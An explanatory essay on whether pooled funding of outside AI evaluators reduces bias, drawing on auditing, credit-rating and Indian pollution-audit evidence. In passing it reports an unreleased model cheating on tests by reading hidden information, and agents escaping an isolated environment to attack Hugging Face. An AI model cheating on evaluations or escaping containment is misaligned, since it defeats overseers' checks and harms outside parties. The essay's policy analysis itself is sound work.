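# Pooled funding for AI evaluators: does it remove bias or only move it?

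## Who pays AI evaluators now, and what a pooled fund would change

AI evaluators are outside organisations that test advanced AI models or check the safety practices of the companies that build them (developers). Most are small non-profits, though some large accounting and consulting firms have entered the field. Developers usually decide which evaluator may examine them, and sometimes they also pay for the examination. Critics argue that this gives evaluators reasons to go easy on their clients. One proposed remedy is a pooled fund, which collects money from many sources through a levy, gifts or taxes. A fund manager chooses and pays the evaluators, so no developer directly pays the organisation that assesses it.

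NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the usual procedure: researchers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping with dangerous biology. Others check for misbehaviour, such as lying or taking actions that nobody assigned. Evaluators may also assess the company's safety procedures instead of the model. If a model is good at hacking, its developer may have to make it refuse certain requests from the general public, and evidence of misbehaviour can lead the company to postpone a release. A bad result can therefore delay the developer or damage its reputation, which is why it matters who controls the evaluator.

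The best-known evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit founded in 2022 by Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind. Its staff test AI agents, which are models that work through many steps without a person directing each one. They give the agents long software and research tasks and record how far the agents get. They also look for behaviour that could undermine a test. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated by reading hidden information.

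Evaluators attracted little public attention until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment and spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to write an account of the incident. In late September, executives of six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. CNBC (2026) noted that it was still unclear how these evaluators would be funded or how much they would see.

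### Four powers over an evaluator

A developer can hold four powers over its evaluator, though arguments about independence usually focus on money. It can select the evaluator, pay it, decide whether to give it more work, and grant or withhold access. Access covers unreleased models, time, computing power, conversations with staff, internal records, and permission to publish.

Whoever pays for an evaluation often also decides who does it, but not always. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from British financial regulation, where the Financial Conduct Authority can order an expert review of a firm it supervises. Sometimes the regulator appoints the reviewer and sometimes the firm does, but the firm pays either way. METR, by contrast, accepts no payment for its evaluations,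 but the developer still decides whether to invite it.

The power over repeat work is probably the least visible. A fixed fee doesn't depend on what the evaluator writes, but the next contract may. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor might ask after an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?" The next contract may also offer better terms. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has asked the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio to review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report. SecureBio currently needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic will have read the review before it decides whether to improve the terms. It said that it would consider wider access and publication rights once the review was complete, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access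 In AI Safety Push*.

A company can shape an evaluator's report by controlling access, even when no money changes hands. For METR's November 2026 study of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, Anthropic supplied internal data over about eleven weeks and let METR interview its employees. METR described the access as unprecedented. Anthropic also redacted parts of the report, which limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. At OpenAI, assessors from Apollo Research, another evaluator, must inform the company before they have a substantive talk with any employee who approaches them without prior approval, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

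When the manager of a pooled fund chooses the evaluators, control over selection, payment and repeat work moves from the developer to the manager. The developer still controls access to its models and records, and only a contract or a law can oblige it to open them. A fund that only holds the money changes much less. If each developer still chose its own evaluator and sent the bill to the pool, the evaluator would still need to please the developer to get the next job.

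### Who pays in late 2026

METR is funded by donations. It lists among its supporters The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several foundations, and the AI Security Institute, a British government body. It refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, and gifts made at their direction. According to CNBC, METR announced in August 2026 that donors had committed about $71 million over the preceding six months. Its contributions in 2024 totaled $13.6 million. Donors may spread a commitment over several years, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the growth is plainly large.

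Some of this money already comes from pools run by the philanthropic groups Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. These pools differ from the proposed remedy because METR must still reach an agreement with each developer whose models it wants to examine. Developers also give METR resources without paying it. OpenAI and Anthropic have provided access, and METR has used their computing credits for its evaluation research. Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, and a new fund would not fix that shortage quickly.

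Anthropic, by contrast, pays one of its evaluators directly. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 18 September 2026) describes how staff of Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. They will test models and safeguards and assess whether models behave as people intend. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture is also a large customer, with the biggest deployment of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

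In the same post the company conceded that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". It wrote, "Long-term, we think funding should come from pooled or government sources," but said it would pay Accenture itself for now because the work was important and urgent. The position predates the Accenture deal, and ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces it to a policy framework that Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic's support is notable because a developer would lose the choice of its evaluator under such a system, but a long-term preference is much weaker than a pledge to pay into a fund.

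Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators are in some tension with paying them directly. The requirements it published in October include holding no shares in Anthropic and not depending on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. A fee from Anthropic can meet the second requirement if it is small beside the evaluator's other income, which may well be true for a firm as large as Accenture but could hardly be true for a non-profit with fewer than fifty full-time staff. A public letter from more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, sets minimum conditions that rule out any payment "contingent on the evaluator's findings" but would allow a flat fee from the developer, according to the passage quoted in AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

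OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four evaluators it had picked itself, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors may be given source code, training data and unfinished models, and may talk with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. Experts who spoke to Reuters saw the problem at both companies as the developer choosing who carries out the review, whatever the source of the money.

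### Who would choose and pay under the new laws

Legislators have begun to write independent verification into law, mostly through independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or approves to check developers' safety practices. Fathom, a policy non-profit, introduced the framework in June 2025. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large developers for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour.

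The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire an IVO, licensed by the Department of Commerce, to assess them every six months. The essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, first published by AI Frontiers, concludes that under this bill and the state frameworks, developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them.

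California enacted two laws in September 2026. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency designates organisations as IVOs if they can show expertise, independence and documented methods. The law does not require developers to obtain an evaluation, so a company that wants one presumably approaches a designated IVO and negotiates the fee. The other law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. The register helps the public see who the auditors are but does not change who hires them.

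Connecticut's May 2026 law creates a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs. A company certified by one of them gains some evidentiary support in a lawsuit but is not fully shielded from liability. The developer would again choose and pay its evaluator, though with at most five to choose from, it has less room to shop around for a lenient one.

Illinois has gone further by requiring, in SB 315, that large frontier developers undergo annual third-party audits for catastrophic risk from 2028. The auditors must be "financially independent" of the companies. Read strictly, this would exclude an auditor that depends on the developer's fees, but such an auditor might argue that it qualifies because it owns no shares in the developer.

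Licensing gives the state a say over who may act as an evaluator, and the threat of losing a licence may discourage the worst conduct. But the developer can still choose which licensed evaluator to pay, and can keep hiring the one it likes.

### Designs for a pooled fund

The most concrete plan for moving those powers came before most of these events. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025), two researchers at AI safety organisations, proposed an AI Assessment Fund that would select and pay the assessors. The leading companies would contribute a suggested 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and philanthropists could add to it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, would convene the founding members and provide the first money. An independent non-profit would then run the fund with advice from industry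 and civil society.

Koivula and Tlaie would attach several rules to the money. Assessors would have to show a record of red-teaming (deliberately provoking a system to expose its flaws) and sound internal security, use approved methods, and move on after a set period with one company. They could report attempted interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Koivula and Tlaie also insist on sufficient access, for which they suggest technical aids such as encrypted analysis and secure test environments. They do not say who would compel a reluctant company to provide access.

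They estimate contributions of roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. This matches 0.05% of the top companies' capital spending, which ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion and so gives $9.5 million to $50 million. If those spending figures are annual, five contributors within that range would give the fund between $47.5 million and $250 million a year.

The estimate is probably somewhat too high, because the proposed levy falls only on capital spending for general-purpose AI, while the range seems to cover all capital spending, which for a large technology company includes much else. The levy would also treat developers unequally, since a company that rents computing power instead of building data centres may record most of the cost as an operating expense and so contribute little, however advanced its models.

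The rate also seems low compared with what Anthropic was planning in late 2026, which was to invest an average of at least $200 million a year alongside Accenture. At 0.05%, a company would need $400 billion in capital spending to contribute that much. If it spent $100 billion, the rate would have to be 0.2%. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's figure covers building capacity as well as evaluations. Still, the largest contribution Koivula and Tlaie foresaw from any one company, about $50 million, is at most a quarter of Anthropic's planned yearly average.

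Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund backed by legislation that would require companies to pay an evaluation fee, on a sliding scale that reflects the expected workload and the complexity of the assessment. One body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs. A fund manager within that body, but with separate governance, would collect the fees and select, assign and pay the evaluators. Companies and IVOs would have no part in governing it, and a publicly accountable body would approve its budget.

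Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting an evaluation plan. A committee would oversee assignments, comparing bids on competence and security before considering cost. If several evaluators qualified, it would rotate the work or hold a competition. The developer could object to an assignment if it documented a conflict of interest or a gap in qualifications, but it could not name a replacement. Evaluators would receive payment as they reached milestones, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The manager would keep a protected reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

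Kalkar and colleagues would secure evaluators' access to information through legal powers rather than through the fund. An arbitration authority would make binding rulings in disputes over information, and an evaluator could report that the evidence was insufficient, so a developer could not get a pass by withholding it. A legislature could grant these powers even if developers kept paying their evaluators directly.

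| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who decides on repeat work | Who grants access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Faculty | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| METR's evaluations | The developer, with METR's agreement | METR's donors | The developer and METR | The developer |
| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | The fund manager | The fund, from company contributions and gifts | The fund manager, with compulsory rotation | The developer |
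| Kalkar and colleagues' fund | The fund manager | The fund, from compulsory fees | The fund manager | The developer, subject to binding arbitration |

An appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists other possible funding sources: insurers, pools administered by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, industry-wide levies managed by an industry body or an independent one, and mixtures of these. Only the regulator's pool and the industry levy are pooled funds in the full sense, and they differ in who would manage them. According to the appendix, even a small levy could pay for a substantial expansion of auditing, but empirical evidence on the alternatives "remains limited", with few exceptions, and the ideal model for the AI industry is still unclear. Most of the evidence comes from other industries, where regulators and researchers have changed who assigns and pays auditors.

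### The claim and the objections to it

The case for a pooled fund rests on the claim that evaluators will shade their reports less once developers no longer choose and pay them. Shading is the difference between what an evaluator reports and what it would report if nobody's reaction mattered to it. Opponents expect shading to persist in some other form, for three main reasons. Evaluators who need the fund manager's next contract may shade their reports to suit the manager. If the manager answers to a government, politicians may press for the findings they prefer. And a developer that neither chose nor paid an evaluator may cooperate less, leaving the evaluator with less to examine.

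## How payment by the assessed company bends a report

A developer's money can affect an evaluator's report in several ways, and a pooled fund would address some of them better than others. Most of these effects appear in auditing and credit rating, where the assessed company has long chosen and paid its assessor.

### Fees still to come

In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo explained why the next contract can matter so much to an auditor. The first audit of a client costs more than later ones because the auditor's staff must learn how the business and its records work. A rival would have to pay for the same learning, and the client would face the disruption of changing auditors, so the existing auditor can charge more than its later audits cost. Economists call this surplus a quasi-rent, and the auditor loses it if the client leaves.

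Suppose a first audit costs the auditor $100,000, and each later annual audit costs $70,000 and can be billed at $90,000. Four later audits would earn the auditor a surplus of $80,000. Competing firms will give up that surplus in advance to win the client, so the winner may offer the first audit for as little as $20,000, a practice accountants call low-balling. The auditor's incentive to please the client comes from the surplus still to come, which it would lose if dismissed. DeAngelo argued that the $80,000 loss on the first audit is already in the past, whatever the auditor then reports. A ban on cheap first audits would leave the later surplus in place.

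The client doesn't need to threaten dismissal, because the auditor can work out what it would lose. But the threat is limited, because a client that dismisses its auditor must train a new one, and an auditor known to have favoured one client may lose the others. An audit firm with hundreds of clients therefore risks losing much more than it could gain by favouring one. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, treats the spread of fee income over many clients as the key private incentive for good audits.

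AI evaluators are badly placed in both respects. An evaluator that works inside a developer for months learns about internal tools, models and staff that a rival would have to study from scratch, so its surplus could be large. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, so a specialist that depends on their fees cannot spread its income widely.

### Shopping for an assessor, and paying too little

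A company can get a flattering report even if every evaluator is honest. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) describes "rating shopping", in which a borrower approaches several credit rating agencies and then does business with the one that offers the best rating.

A company that can choose which evaluator's result to publish can bias a report even when no evaluator shades its findings. Suppose each evaluator's result equals the truth plus an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. If a company sees two results and publishes the better one, the published result will on average be about 0.56 standard deviations too favourable. With three results to choose from the figure is 0.85, and with five it is 1.16. This bias would disappear if someone other than the company assigned the evaluator, even if the company still paid. Shopping also encourages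 shading, because evaluators soon learn that leniency wins work.

Low fees bias reports when they lead evaluators to do less work. A company that needs a certificate but has no use for the information behind it will look for the cheapest one. If competition pushes the fee below the cost of proper testing, the evaluator must lose money or do less, for instance by running fewer tests or trusting the company's own figures. Doing less usually favours the company, since tests that aren't run can't find faults. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, whom the factories chose and paid, worked in this kind of market and often filed false reports. A pooled fund could pay enough to cover the work, but only if it is well financed.

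### Leaning without knowing it

This section has so far assumed that the evaluator knows the truth and has reasons to distort it. But Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, a process they call "moral seduction".

Three of the same researchers later tested whether such leaning happens. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five invented cases in which the accounting rules offered no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the others read that they were working for an outside investor considering an investment in it. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second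 21% (p = 0.037, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a gap less than 4% of the time).

The auditors had never met a client, and no fee depended on their answers. They also had reason to be careful, because all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". But nobody in the experiment worked for a neutral party, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from leniency towards the company and how much from harshness on the investor's behalf.

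The second experiment had an outside benchmark: eight professors of accounting and finance had valued a fictional company at $14 million. The 112 paid volunteers worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller, and an agent for each to advise them on the company's price. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters a private valuation and earned a bonus if it came within $3 million of the professors' figure. Sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents believed their role had lowered their figure by about $0.13 million, but it was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

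Moore and colleagues also varied the agents' pay. Some agents received a flat $9, some shared in their client's profit, and some depended on future business from the client. The type of pay made no significant difference to the private valuations. In a third experiment every agent received a flat fee, and the sellers' agents again valued the company well above the buyers' agents. Agents who never met their client favored the client by less ($1.4 million, against $3.5 million for the rest), but the difference was not statistically significant.

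This is evidence against the idea that a flat fee makes an evaluator neutral, which matters because the researchers' public letter on AI evaluators would permit flat fees from developers. It does not prove that the form of payment is irrelevant, because the second experiment had only 56 agents, about nine in each of six conditions, and could easily have missed a moderate effect. The agents were also mostly young amateurs whose first task was to help one side in a negotiation, which is not an evaluator's job. Still, if working for somebody is enough to bias a judgment, who appoints the evaluator may matter at least as much as where the money comes from.

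### A small model of shading

The deliberate part of shading fits into a simple model, which is an illustration and not an estimate. Let b be the amount of shading, with b = 0 for a fully candid report. L is the income and access that a favourable report protects, counted per unit of shading. It includes future fees, the chance of another contract and continued permission to examine unreleased models. The last symbol, k, stands for how fast the cost of shading grows as detection becomes likelier and the loss of reputation heavier. The evaluator picks the b that makes this expression as large as possible:

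L × b − (k/2) × b²

The first term is the benefit, which rises by L with every extra unit of shading. The second is the cost. Because it contains b squared, it grows slowly at first and then quickly. That seems realistic, since an evaluator can easily defend a slightly generous phrase but not a false pass. At any point, a little more shading brings in L per unit and costs k × b per unit. The evaluator stops where the two are equal, which gives:

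b = L/k

If L is 2 and k is 10, shading is 0.2. If the fees and access at stake double, shading doubles to 0.4. If k then doubles too, shading falls back to 0.2. Reputation and penalties can reduce shading by raising k, but shading stays above zero as long as L is positive.

In this model, ending the developer's payments to the evaluator may not be enough to remove shading. Suppose that fees and repeat contracts make up three quarters of L and access makes up the rest. A fund that took over selection and payment would cut shading by three quarters, but the remaining quarter would persist because the developer would still control access. This estimate leaves out any shading caused by what the evaluator might want from the fund manager.

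The model doesn't cover unconscious leaning, because nobody chooses it. Raising k may also do little to reduce it, since evaluators who believe they are being fair have no reason to fear detection. The model also keeps L the same whatever the result, though in practice a result just short of a pass mark matters much more to the company than one far from it.

### What changed when borrowers began to pay for ratings

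Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. They used to charge investors, but in the 1970s the main American agencies began charging the companies that issue the bonds. This arrangement is called issuer-pays, and its counterpart in AI is developer-pays.

The two largest rating agencies began charging issuers at different times, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared their ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Since both agencies rated the same bonds, a general change in the economy or in the quality of borrowers would not explain this.

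The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, which lowered the issuer's borrowing cost by roughly 10 basis points (a tenth of a percentage point) and saved $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. In the model's terms, shading rose where L was larger.

The rise in ratings could also reflect better information, because issuers that pay an agency may tell it more. More optimistic issuer-paid ratings tended to be followed by higher profits. The rise was confined to bonds with greater conflicts of interest, which fits this explanation less well, but an agency might also learn most from its best-paying clients.

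Herpfer and Maturana studied a more recent market, where they could measure how much each downgrade would cost the client. Some loans, such as Disney's $2.25 billion credit facility of 2005, carry an interest rate that depends on the borrower's credit rating. A downgrade from A+ to A would not have changed Disney's rate, but a further downgrade to A- would have raised it by one basis point, costing Disney up to about $225,000 a year. The median cost of a downgrade in their data was $520,000 a year.

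Herpfer and Maturana found that rating agencies were less likely to downgrade a borrower when the downgrade would cost it more, which suggests that the agencies took their clients' interests into account. When the cost was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in any quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, a fall of 26% from the average. They followed the same loans over time, after the borrower had already picked its agencies, so rating shopping cannot easily explain the result. Agencies were most reluctant to downgrade when their own rating decided the interest rate, particularly for potentially more profitable clients. The pattern also held after a collapse in commodity prices, when the affected borrowers could hardly have hidden their troubles.

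Agencies still downgraded their clients, and a fifth of a rating category is a modest error on a single bond. Larger sums may bring larger errors. A study in the Review of Finance found that the types of security that earned agencies the most revenue also received the most optimistic ratings. In 2005 the agencies earned 2.5 times as much from complex packaged debt, which was at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, as from corporate bonds.

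### Do raters paid by investors do better?

A few agencies still charge investors, and their ratings are a rough guide to what happens when the assessed company doesn't pay. Some comparisons favour these agencies. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), in *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, found that Moody's identified default risk more slowly than Rapid Ratings, which subscribers pay, and ranked borrowers' risk less accurately. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared S&P with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was more likely to give the higher rating where its conflict of interest was severe, for instance where it had rated few of a company's past bonds and so had more business to win. Egan-Jones has an obvious interest in that result and reproduces a summary of the study in its *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies*.

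In the most recent comparison, *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou (2025) compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither payment model produced stricter or more accurate ratings overall. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was laxer, with similar or worse accuracy. Differences in skill, staff and access between agencies can evidently outweigh the effect of who pays. This doesn't contradict the 1974 result, which compares a single agency before and after it changed who paid it. For an AI fund, this implies that a conflicted but expert evaluator may sometimes be more accurate than an independent one that knows less.

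Investors have preferences about ratings too. Those who already own a bond would like its rating to stay high. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards the position of the investor who was their client. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could be expected to scrutinise the rating. Economists have built theories of which payer distorts ratings least, but this evidence suggests that every payer has a preference about the result.

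### How far reputation holds shading back

Rating agencies reply that their business depends on investors trusting their ratings, so no single fee is worth losing that trust. In the model, this amounts to claiming that k is very large. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, which covers ratings from 1997 to 2007, sets out the agencies' argument but notes that several studies have found that the business model still affects ratings.

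There is good evidence for it in auditing. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that auditors were stricter with clients that brought a local office a lot of business, although the theory of future fees would suggest the opposite. Among companies in financial distress, larger clients were more likely to receive a formal warning that they might not survive. Larger clients also made less use of the accounting adjustments that managers can use to flatter their profits. The likely reason is that the failure of a large client attracts lawsuits and publicity, so a larger client raises k as well as L.

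Reputation improves credit ratings under some conditions but not others. Han Xia found that S&P's ratings became three times more responsive to changes in credit risk once Egan-Jones began to cover the same companies, according to the summary by CFA Institute (2014). Egan-Jones gave investors an independent rating to compare with S&P's. Earlier research had found the opposite effect when Fitch, which issuers pay, entered the market, because S&P and Moody's came under pressure to please clients who could now go elsewhere.

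Punishment alone seems to have done less. S&P and Moody's reached large settlements with the American government over inflated ratings from before the 2008 crisis, and both renewed their commitment to rating quality. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the link between a downgrade's cost and its likelihood weakened afterwards; it stayed largely stable from 2001 to 2016. They also found that the banks making the loans charged more where the agency's conflict was worse. Investors who bought the loans later did not seem to take the conflict fully into account, and inflated ratings cannot hurt an agency's reputation among people who don't notice the inflation.

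AI evaluators may be under less pressure to be accurate than rating agencies are. A default exposes a bad rating, and defaults are common enough for researchers to compare agencies' records. A dangerous ability that an evaluator missed may never come to light, or may do so only after the developer has replaced the model. But the field is small, journalists and rival researchers watch it closely, and a non-profit such as METR depends mostly on its credibility.

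### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-documented dispute over developer funding of AI tests concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, announced in November 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI unveiled its model o3 on 20 December with a score of just over 25%, while earlier models had scored below 2%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the test. The forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known either.

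Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the terms of the institute's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all of the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was holding back. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's role. OpenAI also agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

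The secrecy was a failure, and Epoch apologised for it. In the model's terms, hiding the payer lowers k, because outsiders who don't know about a conflict of interest have no reason to check for its effects. There is much less evidence that the results were biased. OpenAI measured the 25% score itself. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it published a score of about 10%, a result unfavourable to its funder. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* lists innocent explanations, including that OpenAI used more computing power and a different set of problems.

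Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives a more direct check on whether OpenAI gained from seeing the answers, by comparing problems whose solutions OpenAI held with problems whose solutions Epoch held back. On the three easier tiers, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the first group and 42% of the second. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the first group and 55% of the second. Neither difference was statistically significant. But Epoch had held back only 53 solutions in the easier tiers, so the results there are compatible with anything from a disadvantage of about 5 percentage points to an advantage of about 25. The check therefore rules out only a very large benefit. It also tests whether OpenAI may have had a head start, not whether Epoch shaded its report.

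Epoch probably had less reason to shade its results than a firm that lives on developers' fees, because it gets most of its money from grants and donations. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists gifts from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving of $4.1 million in April 2024 and $8.5 million a year later. OpenAI has remained a client and paid for a data audit of FrontierMath in 2026. In June of that year, Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the problems. The ranking of models stayed much the same afterwards, and Claude Fable 5, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, held first place, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

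No study appears to measure how much payment by developers biases AI evaluations. Such a study would need to have evaluators paid by different parties test the same model, and have someone with no stake in the result recheck their findings. Comparing existing reports would not be enough, because developers choose their evaluators, and those they choose may already have been more lenient.

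## What happened when auditors were assigned centrally

Economists tested a similar design on factory pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. They changed who chose and paid the auditors at half the factories in a sample, then sent other people to measure pollution from the same chimneys and drains. Soon afterwards, Italy stopped letting mayors choose the accountants who audit their budgets. The Italian reform changed who chose the auditors but not who paid them, so comparing it with the Indian experiment helps to show which part of a pooled fund matters.

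### The Gujarat experiment

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, and the High Court responded by ordering polluting factories to undergo regular audits, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie, which funds evaluations of development policy, helped to pay for the experiment. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit in three seasons of the year, sample the air and waste water, and report to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

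The safeguards achieved little. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the board, the auditors and the factories all considered the audits unreliable. Some reports sold for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), and the average price was about 24,000. Proper sampling at a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

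The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, during 2009 and 2010. Of these, 233 were randomly assigned to a new arrangement and 240 stayed with the old one. Under the new arrangement, the researchers chose an auditor at random for each factory, and the factory had to accept that auditor. They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then rechecked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, by visiting unannounced and taking the same samples at the same places.

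In the second year the researchers also tied the fee to accuracy, as measured by the rechecks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges rechecked a sample of factories under the old arrangement, without warning the auditors. The clearest results were for dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors hired by the factories reported 93% of readings within the legal limit, with 73% of readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The rechecks put only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. They also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had reported. An auditor who wants only to avoid trouble has no reason to pay for a measurement that would prove a factory spotless, so some of the errors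 came from saving work and didn't favour the client.

Across all the pollutants, the rechecks found 56% of readings within the limits, while the auditors had reported about 85%. Duflo and colleagues conclude that 29% of readings were falsely reported as compliant. Under the new arrangement, that share fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 5%. Auditors under the new arrangement still reported 39% of dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

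The shading of readings in Gujarat evidently depended much more on the arrangement than on the character of the audit firm. Some firms worked under both arrangements at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself, which helps rule out the possibility that the better-paid work simply drew better auditors. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the researchers had assigned and paid it than when the factory had. A direct comparison with the rechecks points the same way but rests on far fewer readings, and chance could more easily explain it (p = 0.12).

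The treated factories also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other factories (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and most of it was in water pollution. A few factories with extremely high readings account for part of the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if those readings are capped. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

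The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. It issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory exceeded it by less than half. Factories had reason to fear an accurate report only if the board was likely to act on it. The same presumably holds for AI developers, who have less reason to change a model after an accurate evaluation if nobody can delay its release.

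### Which of the four changes did the work

Duflo and colleagues tested random assignment, pooled payment, rechecks and accuracy pay as a package because their sample was too small to test each separately. They also doubted some of the changes would work alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, a flat fee from a pool would not stop them from picking lenient ones. Rechecks would be less effective if auditors could still win clients by being known as lenient. An assigned auditor paid 24,000 rupees would still lose money by doing the job properly.

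Auditors under the new arrangement reported more pollution from the first season of the first year, before they were offered a bonus for accuracy, so some combination of assignment, the pooled fee and the rechecks must account for that early gap. The gap then narrowed, presumably because the factories were getting cleaner. At the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend.

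Since the average fee hadn't changed, the most likely cause of the jump is the link between pay and accuracy. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result because every treated auditor moved to accuracy pay at the same time, so the estimate depends on how the trend would have continued without the change. The researchers had also shown each auditor how the new formula would have scored its first-year reports, so some of the jump may have come from auditors learning that their accuracy was being measured.

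Rechecks alone seem to have improved audits. When the colleges extended them to factories that still chose and paid their own auditors, audit firms that had recently had a client rechecked became more accurate at other such factories. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but it matters for AI policy because a regulator could order rechecks without setting up a fund.

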